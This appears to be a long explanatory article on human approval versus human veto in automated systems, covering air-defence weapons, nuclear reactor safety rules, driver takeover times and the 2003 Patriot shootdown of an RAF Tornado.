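# Human approval and human veto in autonomous weapons and safety-critical automation

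## What it means to be in the loop or on the loop

An automatic system is human-in-the-loop if it cannot act until a person approves, and human-on-the-loop if it acts unless a supervising person stops it. Designers of weapons, nuclear reactors, aircraft, trains, cars and medical devices use both arrangements, often within the same product. A third term, human-out-of-the-loop, applies when nobody can approve or stop an individual action once the system is running, as with a car's airbag.

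A hypothetical air-defence battery has a radar, a computer, a launcher and one operator at a console. The radar picks up a fast object. The computer classes it as an incoming missile, works out where an interceptor could meet it and shows the result on the operator's screen. In the first mode, the screen also shows a button marked "engage", and the interceptor stays in its launcher until the operator presses it. In the second mode, it shows a countdown and a button marked "cancel", and the interceptor launches when the countdown reaches zero unless the operator cancels.

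The radar, software and crew are the same in both modes, which differ only in what happens if the operator does nothing. In the first mode the battery holds its fire, and in the second it shoots. This is true whether the operator agrees with the computer, is unsure, is looking at another part of the screen, or is unconscious.

In its second mode, the battery is a default-to-action system, which means it acts when no person responds. The operator can then influence a shot only during the veto window, which runs from the moment the machine shows what it is about to do until the last moment a person can prevent the effect.

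### Ten levels of automation

An early attempt to grade such arrangements came from undersea robotics. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people on the surface control remote vehicles and their mechanical arms. Murky water obscures the operator's view and signals arrive late, so it made sense to let a computer do short stretches of work alone while a person watched. One experimental arm at MIT at the time could take a nut off a bolt by following a stored list of commands. The operator could interrupt it by pulling on the control stick or pressing a stop button, and the arm then stayed still until the operator signalled again.

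Sheridan and Verplank proposed a ten-level scale for how a person and a computer divide labour. Later writers mostly use the version in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which runs roughly as follows. The last column is not part of the scale.

| Level | What the computer does | If the person does nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
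| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts | No action |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | No action |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | No action |
| 4 | Suggests one option | No action |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | No action |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts | The machine acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The machine acts |
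| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | The machine acts |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | The machine acts |
| 10 | Decides and acts with no regard to the person | The machine acts |

Human-factors engineers call level 5 management by consent and level 6 management by exception. The two levels are adjacent on the scale, but the entry in the last column reverses between them. The battery's first mode is level 5 and its second is level 6.

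Level 7 marks another break, because the person learns about an action only after the machine has taken it and can no longer veto it. If the time allowed for a veto at level 6 is too short for anyone to use, the system is in practice at level 7, regardless of how its manual describes it.

Parasuraman and his colleagues also divide the machine's work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can set the level of automation separately for each. In both modes, the battery's computer finds and classifies objects without the operator's help, so the first two stages are highly automated. The modes differ only at the last stage, in whether the machine may carry out the action it has chosen. Calling the battery "highly automated" would therefore be true in both modes but would leave out this difference, which is what the operator most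 needs to know. Parasuraman and his colleagues also warn that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. An operator who used to search a radar picture for threats now judges whether the computer has correctly identified one.

The practice of grading automation by level spread well beyond undersea work. FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter in the US aviation regulator's human factors design standard, lists its own levels from high to low.

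The best-known definitions of the loop terms for weapons come from the November 2012 report *Losing Humanity* by Human Rights Watch. It defined weapons with a human in the loop as those that select targets and use force only on a human command, weapons with a human on the loop as those that do so under the supervision of an operator who can override them, and weapons with a human out of the loop as those that do so with no human input. Human Rights Watch wanted a ban on fully autonomous weapons, and it counted among them some on-the-loop weapons whose supervision is so limited that the operator's veto exists only on paper.

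### A gate and a switch

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish being in the loop from being on the loop by the person's causal role. An action that requires approval cannot happen without it, whereas a process subject to veto runs unless someone stops it. They argue that the person's role changes in kind between levels 5 and 6, although the scale presents the change as one more increment. The words "in" and "on" suggest that the approver is simply closer to the action than the supervisor, a picture that Baum and Laux think obscures more than it clarifies.

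Their definitions are stricter than the metaphors suggest. A person is in the loop of a decision process if no possible run of the process can produce an effective output without that person's contribution. A default run is one in which nobody outside the process intervenes. A person is on the loop if every default run produces an effective output, but in some possible run the person steps in and prevents, modifies or overrides it.

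One way to apply this is to consider what the battery would do without its operator. In the first mode it would never fire, and in the second it would fire at everything the computer classes as a threat. How carefully the operator works does not affect whether they are in or on the loop. An operator who presses "engage" within half a second, without reading the screen, is still in the loop, and one who carefully studies every track while the countdown runs is still on it.

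Baum and Laux say that a supervisor who judges a shot to be right and deliberately doesn't cancel it has approved it only if the system requires that endorsement. If the output cannot take effect without a sign-off, the sign-off is a gate, however routine it has become. If the shot would have gone ahead anyway, the supervisor's endorsement made no causal difference to it, though the watching still has value because the supervisor would have vetoed a bad shot. When a supervisor does press "cancel", the result depends on that person as fully as any result depends on an approver, so for that one event the two roles look identical. They differ on all other occasions, when the approver is still necessary and the supervisor is not.

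These definitions do not always give a system a single label. Suppose the battery fires at missiles by default but needs approval to fire at aircraft. Removing the operator would stop it from firing at aircraft but not at missiles, so the battery as a whole meets neither definition. Firing at missiles and firing at aircraft should therefore be classed as separate processes.

Baum and Laux distinguish three roles by when a person can exercise a veto. In the synchronous role, a person watches the system as it runs and can intervene before the output takes effect, as the battery's operator can during the countdown. In the asynchronous role, a person reviews what the system has done, for example through daily logs or a weekly audit, and changes how it will behave in future. An officer who reads the engagement record each morning and adjusts the classification software has this role, but she cannot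 recall an interceptor launched the night before.

A veto is synchronous if a person can use it to stop each decision before it takes effect, however long the delay. For example, the veto is synchronous when a system holds its decisions until someone has reviewed the day's batch, then releases those the reviewer has not rejected.

In the anticipatory role, a person sets in advance the bounds within which the system may act, such as the sector of sky in which the battery may engage, and does not watch individual decisions. Design choices also restrict what a machine will later do, but Baum and Laux distinguish anticipatory control from design because it applies to a system already in service, concerns a particular deployment, and can be revised as people see how the system behaves. A choice that nobody can revisit during the system's life counts as design.

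Using "on the loop" for people who can stop an action, people who review it afterwards and people who set its limits in advance stretches the term beyond its use in the weapons debate. Someone who reads the logs the next morning, or who set the permitted sector the day before, can neither approve nor stop a shot as it is fired. In the older vocabulary, that person is out of the loop for the shot, though still in charge of the battery. Both usages are defensible, but they should not be mixed, because readers will take "on the loop" to mean that someone is ready to cancel the shot. It is safer to keep the term for a supervisor who can stop the individual action, and to call the other two roles after-the-fact review and setting limits in advance.

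A person's causal position also leaves open where their judgement comes from. Baum and Laux describe a radiologist who weighs an AI system's marks on a mammogram against her own reading of the image and the patient's history, so she could have formed a view without the system. They contrast her with a surgeon who sees structures beneath the tissue only through computer images laid over the patient, and whose view therefore depends on the machine. The battery's operator is closer to the surgeon, since a symbol on the console may be all she knows of the object. Requiring her approval lets her stop the battery from firing, but does not by itself ensure that her judgement is independent of the system.

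### The American definitions

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems. The most influential national definitions come from Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in November 2012, the same month as the Human Rights Watch report. The current published version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

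Under the directive, an autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is a subtype designed to let operators intervene and end an engagement before unacceptable levels of damage occur. A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended, once activated, to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

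*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published in the national-security law journal Just Security in July 2026, matches these categories with the loop terms. Semi-autonomous roughly corresponds to in the loop, and operator-supervised comes closest to on the loop. An autonomous weapon with no supervision is then out of the loop. These matches work as a first approximation, but several are imprecise.

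The homing missile is the clearest case. The directive counts "fire and forget" munitions as semi-autonomous, including those that lock on to a target only after launch. Such a missile flies towards an area, switches on its seeker and steers at what the seeker finds. The operator's choice of target holds only if nothing else of the right kind is in the seeker's view at that moment, and the directive relies on tactics and procedures to make this as likely as possible. If the wrong ship has sailed into view, the missile may attack it instead of the ship the operator approved, with no further check to prevent this.

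Approving a target group can also weaken the link between a person's decision and each strike. A "specific target group" must be discrete, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks rather than all tanks of one model. One approval can therefore cover many strikes, and it may no longer fit the situation when the weapon arrives. Just Security describes a drone swarm sent against a formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The definition does not make clear whether the swarm may then search the area for them one at a time. If the swarm does so, it is hard to maintain that a person selected each tank.

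The supervised category does not exactly match level 6 either. On the ten-level scale, the veto comes before the machine acts. The directive requires that the operator be able to end an engagement before damage becomes unacceptable, so a supervised weapon could fire its first round before anyone could object, as long as the operator could stop the rest.

The hardware alone also doesn't show whether a person is in or on the loop. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril. The company marketed it as having an "operator on the loop", and the drone can carry out a whole mission by itself. Yet according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, the operator makes the final decision to attack or abort, which puts that person in the loop. Like the imaginary battery, the Altius has two possible defaults, and the people who field it choose between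 them. The Pentagon requires a weapon with both modes to go through the senior review for autonomous weapons, unless an exemption applies.

These definitions may soon change. In a 2026 memorandum, the White House told the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days, but no revised text is public yet.

### Which decision?

One objection to these terms is that "the loop" means nothing until someone specifies which decision it refers to. Every machine in use has a person in some loop, if only because a person turned it on. An autonomous weapon, as the directive defines it, acts "once activated", and activation requires a human decision. A government could therefore truthfully say that any weapon it owns has a human in the loop.

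Recent official language is ambiguous about whether a human must approve an action or can only veto it. The US military revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg News report carried by NDTV that June. The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning that a human initiates actions, and describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A computer could initiate a strike by proposing it and still need a person's approval to proceed, so the phrase about monitoring could describe level 5 as easily as level 6. Asked about the change, a Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", but did not list which decisions count as critical, so the scope of that assurance is unclear.

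The complaint is right about loose usage, but the distinction still holds. Baum and Laux accept that the label depends on how one defines the decision process, and they illustrate this with a single vehicle. Suppose a car asks its driver to confirm each lane change, picks its own route around traffic unless the driver overrides it, and brakes by itself in an emergency. For lane changes the driver is in the loop, since the car stays in its lane without confirmation. For routing the driver is on the loop, since the car follows its own route if he does nothing. Emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to correct, so the driver has no veto in the moment. If he can adjust the system's sensitivity or the distance at which it triggers, perhaps within a range fixed by law, he has a say only in advance. Whether a human is in the loop therefore has a definite answer for each decision, but no useful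 answer for the car as a whole.

The same approach clarifies the case of the homing missile. An operator is in the loop when deciding to launch against a chosen ship. Once the missile cannot be recalled, the operator is out of the loop for deciding which object in the seeker's view to strike. The term "semi-autonomous" describes only the first decision, although a mistake in the second would cause the damage.

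Even after naming the decision, people can disagree about how finely to divide the process. An army that wants to report human control can focus on the launch order, while a critic can focus on the final seconds of flight, and both uses fit the definitions. For judging a safeguard, it is more useful to focus on the last point at which the harm can still be avoided, because that is where it matters whether the machine waits or proceeds if a person doesn't respond.

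## How much time a person has, and which default does less harm

A supervisor can stop a machine only during the veto window, and a subtraction gives its length. Start with the time from the beginning of the event to the harm. Take away the time the machine needs to detect the event and announce what it will do, and the time a stop command needs to take effect:

veto window = time to harm − time to detect and announce − time for a stop to take effect

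Suppose the imaginary air-defence battery mistakes an airliner for a missile, and its interceptor would hit the airliner 40 seconds after the radar first picked it up. The computer takes 12 seconds to track and classify the object and start the countdown. If the crew can order an interceptor to destroy itself in flight, and the order takes 3 seconds to work, the operator has 25 seconds to save the airliner. If the crew can't recall an interceptor, the operator has only until launch. The interceptor would take 20 seconds to reach the airliner, so the operator would have 8 seconds.

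In those 8 or 25 seconds the operator has to notice the alarm, understand what the object is, decide, and press the button. Some people never notice the alarm, which is a different problem from being slow. Designers can lengthen the window with longer-range sensors, a faster stop or a longer countdown. But if the object really is a missile, the battery must launch early enough to hit it, so the missile's flight time limits how long anyone can spend deciding.

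An approval system has a similar window, but it closes at the last moment when acting would still help. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide from Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), divides the time available during a reactor fault into three parts. The plant first needs time to detect the fault and alert the operators. The last part is the time a safety system needs to bring the reactor to a safe condition once someone has started it. Engineers can calculate or measure the first and last parts. The operators have the time in between, and whoever runs a plant that relies on them must show that they will finish acting before it runs out.

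### What silence costs

When a person can't respond in the time available, the default takes effect. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates which default then does less harm.

Let p be the chance that the threat behind an alarm is real, M the cost of a miss (failing to act against a real threat) and F the cost of a false alarm (acting when there was no threat). Suppose nobody has time to respond. A battery that waits for approval never fires, so it loses M whenever the threat is real, an average of pM per alarm. A battery that fires unless someone vetoes always fires, so it loses F whenever the threat is not real, an average of (1 − p)F. Acting by default is better only if (1 − p)F is smaller than pM, which rearranges to:

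p > F / (F + M)

With M = 100 and F = 20, the threshold is 20/120, or about 0.167. If half of all alarms are real, the approval system loses 50 per alarm and the veto system loses 10. If only one alarm in a hundred is real, the approval system loses 1 and the veto system loses 19.8.

Now suppose the person has ample time and judges 95% of cases correctly, whether or not the threat is real. At p = 0.5, letting through 5% of real threats adds 0.5 × 0.05 × 100 = 2.5 to the expected harm, and firing at 5% of harmless objects adds 0.5 × 0.05 × 20 = 0.5. The total is 3 under either arrangement, because the person always answers and the default is never used.

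Most real cases fall between these extremes. If the person answers in time in a fraction q of cases, the approval system's loss exceeds the veto system's by (1 − q) × [pM − (1 − p)F], so the default matters in proportion to how often the person doesn't answer in time.

| Chance the threat is real | How often the person answers in time | Average loss, approval system | Average loss, veto system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
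| 0.5 | Never | 50 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 90% | 7.7 | 3.7 |
| 0.5 | Always | 3 | 3 |
| 0.01 | Never | 1 | 19.8 |
| 0.01 | 90% | 1.04 | 2.92 |
| 0.01 | Always | 1.04 | 1.04 |

In the bottom rows, where real threats are rare, the 95%-accurate person does slightly worse than a battery that never fires, at 1.04 against 1. This is because nearly every object is harmless, and the person wrongly shoots at 5% of the harmless ones.

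Only the ratio of M to F affects the threshold. If a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, acting by default is better whenever more than one alarm in a hundred is real. An unnecessary reactor shutdown mostly loses electricity, while a failure to shut down could release radiation, so automatic shutdown makes sense even if most alarms are false. A battery that might hit an airliner is a harder case because F is also very large. Its p also changes, because an unidentified fast object is much more likely to be a missile during a bombardment than on a quiet day in peacetime. The better default for the same battery can therefore reverse within a week.

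The model leaves out some reasons against acting by default. It treats each alarm as a separate event, but one software fault can produce many false alarms at once, and a veto system would act on all of them before anyone worked out what was wrong. It also assumes that a person judges equally well when approving and when vetoing, which is doubtful. Nobody can measure M and F the way they can measure a response time, so two people who accept the calculation may still disagree about the default because they disagree about how bad it would be to shoot down the wrong aircraft.

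### How quickly people take over

Most measurements of how fast a person can take control from a machine come from car drivers. Typically, a volunteer sits in a driving simulator while the automation drives. The car then issues a takeover request, and researchers time how long the volunteer takes to brake, steer or press a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. These yielded 520 average takeover times, each for one group of drivers in one condition. The averages had a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds, and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

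Part of that spread reflects how much time drivers believed they had. The slowest average came from an experiment that gave them a 60-second countdown. Zhang and colleagues also cite an earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton, in which drivers given 3 seconds took 1.14 seconds on average and those given 7 seconds took 3.04. People with more time check their mirrors and adjust their seating before they take the wheel. The mean of 2.72 seconds therefore partly reflects how long people chose to take, so it isn't the limit of how fast they can respond.

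Holding a phone or other device added 1.33 seconds to the average takeover time. Drivers were a second faster on their second takeover than on their first. This makes the results harder to apply to the road, because most of the studies put the same volunteers through several conditions, whereas an ordinary driver may go months between urgent requests. Estimates of how much a warning helps vary. Zhang and colleagues found that a takeover request saved 0.58 seconds on average, while *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, reports a 64.7% reduction.

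For safety, the slow drivers matter more than the average one. Takeover times have a long right tail, meaning that a minority of people take far longer than the rest. Suppose that the times follow a lognormal curve, a common shape for such data, with a mean of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5 (again, invented figures). A window equal to the 3-second mean would be too short for about 41% of drivers, a 6-second window for about 4%, and a 10-second window for about 0.3%. If a million cars each made one request a day, some 2,700 drivers a day would answer too late even with the 10-second window.

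The slowest drivers on real roads probably take longer to respond than this curve suggests, because some are asleep or drunk. Zhang and colleagues point out that collision risk depends on such outliers, and that their analysis can't determine how much time would be safe. The published averages also leave out participants who never responded, so they make drivers look faster than they are. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car.

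In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) reviewed 100 articles on takeovers. From 1,143 real-car takeovers reported by four manufacturers, they calculated an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds, less than half the figure from the mostly simulated studies. The drivers, situations and equipment all differed, so the gap doesn't prove that simulators inflate takeover times. The paper concludes that no single fixed window suits everyone, and proposes that the car predict how long each driver will need in a given situation and add a buffer.

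Giving a driver more time to take over also helps only up to a point. Liang and colleagues describe an inverted U, in which takeovers improve as the window grows beyond what the driver needs, then worsen as it becomes unnecessarily long. A driver who gets a request well before any visible problem may take it for a false alarm and ignore it. They describe this pattern qualitatively, without measuring where it peaks, and the adaptive window remains a proposal.

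These studies mostly measure time from when the car issues a request. In ordinary use of today's driver assistance, where the driver has to watch the road throughout, the car often issues no request. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, examined 6,206 takeovers in recordings from 364 drivers on real roads, all while the car was keeping its lane or following another vehicle. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver was on the loop in the full sense, beginning to act before the system switched off.

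The danger often continued after drivers stepped in. In 2,031 cases the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance disengaged. In 78.5% of them the shortest time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average margin reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the handover. Taking over did not necessarily make things worse, since drivers tend to intervene when a situation is already deteriorating. But braking takes time to work, and the last term of the subtraction has to include that time. A designer who counts only the time until the driver touches the brake will overestimate the veto window.

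### No credit for the first half hour

A reactor operator has a harder task than a driver, because dozens of alarms may sound together and different faults can produce similar readings. Nuclear regulators have responded by requiring plants to stay safe for a while without any help from the operators.

In Britain, ONR expects safety systems to start automatically for any fault that needs a response within about 30 minutes, so that no human action is necessary during that time. Germany's 30-minute rule has the same purpose, and western European regulators have adopted a common version for existing reactors. The European period starts at the fault itself, while the British one starts slightly later, when operators receive an indication that a safety system is needed. Guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency suggests allowing at least 30 minutes for actions in the control room and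 60 minutes for those elsewhere in the plant.

The half hour is a design principle that forces engineers to build big enough safety systems, for example with enough cooling water that nobody has to top it up early on. ONR says it did not come from any systematic analysis of how long operators need. The reasoning behind the rule is that people are most likely to make mistakes just after an event begins, when they are under stress and don't yet know what is happening. If analysis shows that diagnosis would take longer than 30 minutes, the longer figure applies. The rule can be too strict for simple jobs. ONR's example is a crane driver who has control of the load and can deal with any fault by stopping the crane.

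American practice used a more detailed scale. The American Nuclear Society (ANS) standard ANSI/ANS-58.8, *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994), sets minimum times that must pass before a designer may count on an operator's action. *A Study of Time Response for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2014) gives the values, which depend on how often engineers expect an event. A "manipulation" is a single step, such as turning a switch.

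| Type of event | Expected frequency per reactor per year | Time for diagnosis | Time for action | Total with one manipulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moderately frequent | At least 1 in 10 | 5 minutes | 1 minute, plus 1 per manipulation | 7 minutes |
| Infrequent | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10 minutes | 3 minutes, plus 1 per manipulation | 14 minutes |
| Limiting fault | 1 in a million to 1 in 100 | 20 minutes | 5 minutes, plus 1 per manipulation | 26 minutes |

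Rarer events get longer times, presumably because operators have less practice with them and the consequences tend to be worse.

Lee and colleagues, engineers at a Korean power-plant design company, argue that assuming a flat 30-minute delay before operators act is too conservative for more common events. Safety analyses for several Korean plants assume this delay after a break in the letdown line, a pipe that carries coolant out of the reactor circuit. The regulator accepted operator action after 10 minutes for the American design on which those plants are based. A longer assumed delay makes the calculated accident worse and reduces the safety margin. Lee and colleagues concede that someone would have to verify the shorter times for the Korean plants before using them.

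The reliability of the shorter times is open to question. According to Lee and colleagues, they come from simulator measurements in 1984 and were set at a level meant to cover 95% of responses. In 1995, staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed endorsing the standard to settle a long-running safety issue, but the NRC's advisory committee advised against it because the technical basis was not available for review. The current edition, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), which ANS reaffirmed in 2024, covers methods for calculating and validating the time each action needs.

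In *Item B-17*, the NRC's record of that safety issue, analysts assumed that automatic controls would fail about once in 10,000 demands, and that trained operators would fail once in 100 during the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later. On those figures, automating an early action would cut failures a hundredfold. But the figures were assumptions in a cost estimate, and the analysts acknowledged that its result could be off by a factor of ten to a hundred in either direction. The NRC eventually closed the issue without new requirements, citing better training, better emergency procedures and plant-by-plant safety reviews.

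The British version of the 30-minute rule for reactors takes away the operators' veto, so a reactor under it is not a human-on-the-loop system with a long window for intervening. During the first half hour, operators should not be able to switch off or weaken a safety system for as long as a protection signal calls for it. They may start a system before the automatic controls do if they see the need, and they may step in if a system fails to work properly. In terms of the model, the regulator has decided that a miss is so much worse than a false alarm that a hurried veto would do more harm than good.

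### A car that stops if nobody answers

Road vehicles can't wait half an hour for a driver to respond, so international car rules handle a driver's silence differently. United Nations Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer and control speed within a lane while the driver does something else. It came into force in January 2021, and the United Nations (2020) treaty record lists 57 parties.

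While the system is on, it must handle every situation, including its own failures. When the driver needs to take over, the system issues a transition demand and shuts off any film or email on the car's built-in screens, according to the text reproduced by MarkLines, an automotive information service. The driver can also take over at any time. If the driver doesn't respond to the demand, the car slows to a stop in a minimum-risk manoeuvre. It must wait at least 10 seconds after the demand before starting this manoeuvre, unless there is a severe failure.

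The 10 seconds are well above the 2.72-second mean, but the safety of the arrangement doesn't depend on every driver responding in time. A sleeping driver will miss a 10-second window as surely as a 3-second one. That driver's safety depends on the car continuing to drive during the wait and then reaching a tolerable end condition, which engineers call a fallback state. Here the fallback state is a stop. A stationary car on a motorway is a hazard, but regulators evidently judged it less dangerous than a moving car with nobody in control.

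At higher speeds, the system has to drive the car farther during the wait. The original regulation capped the system at 60 km/h, at which a car covers about 170 metres in 10 seconds. According to GlobalAutoRegs' database entry *UN R157* (2021), amendments in force since January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and added provisions on lane changes and the minimum-risk manoeuvre. At 130 km/h, the car covers about 360 metres in the same time.

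Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that on 24 June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, which don't need a driver who can respond to a takeover request. The manufacturer has to run a safety management system and present a safety case, a documented argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a parallel set of global rules, which require monitoring after the vehicles go on sale and evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads that the system can perform the entire driving task safely. Takeover time is irrelevant when there is no driver to take over, so the vehicle must be able to reach a safe stop by itself, a responsibility that Regulation 157 divides between the car and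 its driver.

The new regulation, No. 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) received the draft on 28 July and will treat it as adopted unless enough member states object within six months of its notice, so it can't take effect before late January 2027. It doesn't replace Regulation 157, which was also up for possible amendment at the same June session, according to the Council of the EU. Cars that require a driver to take over when prompted will therefore remain on the road alongside vehicles that have no driver.

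## Weapons that fire unless a person stops them

A car can slow to a stop if its driver doesn't respond, but a ship under missile attack has no comparable fallback because the missile keeps coming. Navies therefore carry guns that can fire without waiting for a person's approval. The best known is Phalanx, an American radar-guided cannon that serves as a ship's last layer of defence against missiles. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) dates it to 1980 and lists it in 25 navies.

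### One engagement by a close-in gun

A Phalanx mount carries its own radars and computer. Its search radar sweeps the sky and the sea surface, and when it detects an object, a tracking radar locks on and measures the object's distance, speed and direction. The computer classifies the object as a threat if it is approaching, its path could bring it into the ship, and its speed falls within set limits. The computer does not check identification friend or foe (IFF), the system in which a friendly aircraft's transponder automatically answers a coded radio query. It could therefore treat a friendly aircraft on the wrong course as a missile.

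In automatic mode, the gun fires on any target that meets its criteria as soon as the target comes within range, at up to 75 rounds a second. The radar tracks both the bullets and the target, and the computer adjusts the aim to close the gap between them. The gun keeps firing until kill assessment shows that the target has broken up or turned away. It then stops, and the mount goes back to searching.

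In manual mode the gun fires only when an operator commands it to. In automatic mode it fires unless the operator presses a hold-fire control. Pressing the control before the burst prevents the engagement, but once the burst has begun it stops only the remaining rounds.

The time for that decision depends on the missile's speed and on where the radar first picks it up. Sea-skimming missiles fly a few metres above the water to stay below the horizon. A radar 15 metres up can't see an object 5 metres up until it is about 25 km away, however powerful the radar is. (The distance in kilometres is roughly 4.1 times the sum of the square roots of the two heights in metres.)

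Suppose the gun's own smaller radar detects the missile at 8 km and the computer takes 4 seconds to track and test it. The gun opens fire at 2 km and has to finish by 500 metres, because wreckage from a missile destroyed any closer would still hit the ship. These are round numbers for illustration.

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From the horizon to the ship | 84 seconds | 28 seconds |
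| From detection at 8 km to opening fire at 2 km | 20 seconds | 6.7 seconds |
| Left for a veto after tracking and testing | 16 seconds | 2.7 seconds |
| Firing time, from 2 km to 500 metres | 5 seconds | 1.7 seconds |

Against the slower missile, an alert operator could look at the track and stop a mistaken shot. Against the faster one, the operator has about as long as an average driver took to grab the wheel in the simulator studies, and must identify the object as well as react. Manual mode doesn't help, because every second of hesitation past the 2 km mark reduces the firing time, and an operator who approves 2 seconds late against the faster missile has no time left to shoot. A person's real control is over the earlier decision to switch the gun to automatic.

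### What each system waits for

Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, can operate with either human approval or human veto. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), the operator is in the loop in semi-automatic mode and on the loop in automatic mode, and can abort the interceptor in flight in either mode. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked on air defence for more than 35 years, complains mainly that automatic mode gives operators few points at which to influence an engagement short of stopping it.

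The logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for intercepting a salvo of nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, in air full of friendly and civilian aircraft, where a computer is much more likely to misclassify something. Hawley's early studies found that Patriot's rules worked too poorly in unusual or ambiguous cases for this environment. The Army fielded Patriot in 1984 with guidance not to use automatic mode. Crews switched to it in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles left too little time for the semi-automatic procedure.

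Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers and on several allied ships, directs longer-range missiles. Its crew can order each launch, but Scharre and Horowitz also list it among weapons with a supervised mode, in which it engages threats that match rules people programmed in advance.

Armoured vehicles carry active protection systems, such as Israel's Trophy and Russia's Arena, which destroy an incoming rocket just before it hits. A rocket-propelled grenade travelling at 300 m/s covers 100 metres in a third of a second. Nobody can approve or veto a shot in that time, so the crew is out of the loop for the individual shot. They can only decide whether to switch the system on and, after a mistake, off. Scharre and Horowitz class these systems as on the loop, but concede that operators may be unable to prevent a first wrong engagement.

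Israel's Iron Dome intercepts short-range rockets. Its computer predicts where each rocket will land, so the battery can save its interceptors for rockets heading towards people. Public accounts differ on whether a soldier has to approve each launch, although Iron Dome has a reputation for being fully autonomous.

| System | What needs approval | What needs a veto |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phalanx | Every burst in manual mode | Every burst in automatic mode |
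| Aegis | Launches that the crew orders one by one | In supervised mode, launches at tracks that match programmed rules |
| Patriot | Every launch in semi-automatic mode | Every launch in automatic mode |
| Iron Dome | Unclear; accounts differ | Unclear; accounts differ |
| Vehicle active protection | Switching the system on | Each shot in principle, though there is no time to stop one |

In 2015 Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries with supervised defensive systems that can select and engage targets. These systems shoot at missiles, rockets and aircraft, and their crews are close enough to disconnect them by hand, so the figure is not a count of countries with unsupervised autonomous weapons. It also includes countries whose only such system was still in development. South Africa seems to be counted for a vehicle system that was not yet in service. A country that owns a weapon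 with an automatic mode may also seldom use that mode.

The count is also eleven years old. It includes 13 countries that operate Patriot, whereas *Patriot*, a profile by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists 18. The *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue* (2021) includes several systems missing from the 2015 appendix, such as Israel's Arrow and Russia's S-500. An entry in a catalogue of automated features doesn't prove that a system can fire by default, so the current number of countries is uncertain.

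### The Tornado

Late on 22 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, two Royal Air Force Tornado jets were flying back to their base in Kuwait while a Patriot missile crew watched for Iraqi ballistic missiles. As the second jet began its descent, the crew's screen showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no answer. They fired an interceptor, which killed both men in the Tornado.

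The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, found that the computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile was far too broad. It covered types from around the world, and a descending Tornado's profile fitted it. The inquiry thought the criteria should have matched the missiles Iraq was known to have.

Identification failed both in the aircraft and on the ground. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit warnings didn't show, so its crew thought it was working. The battery could send encrypted queries, but nobody had loaded the codes for the simpler unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and it could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring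 battery. Its crew therefore couldn't see the wider air traffic, which might have helped them recognise a returning jet.

The crew had about a minute to decide. FlightGlobal reports that they were monitoring up to 50 tracks and were newly trained, although the British inquiry calls them fully trained. The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes from classification to destruction. That includes the interceptor's flight, but a 25 km flight takes well under a minute, so the two timings don't quite agree.

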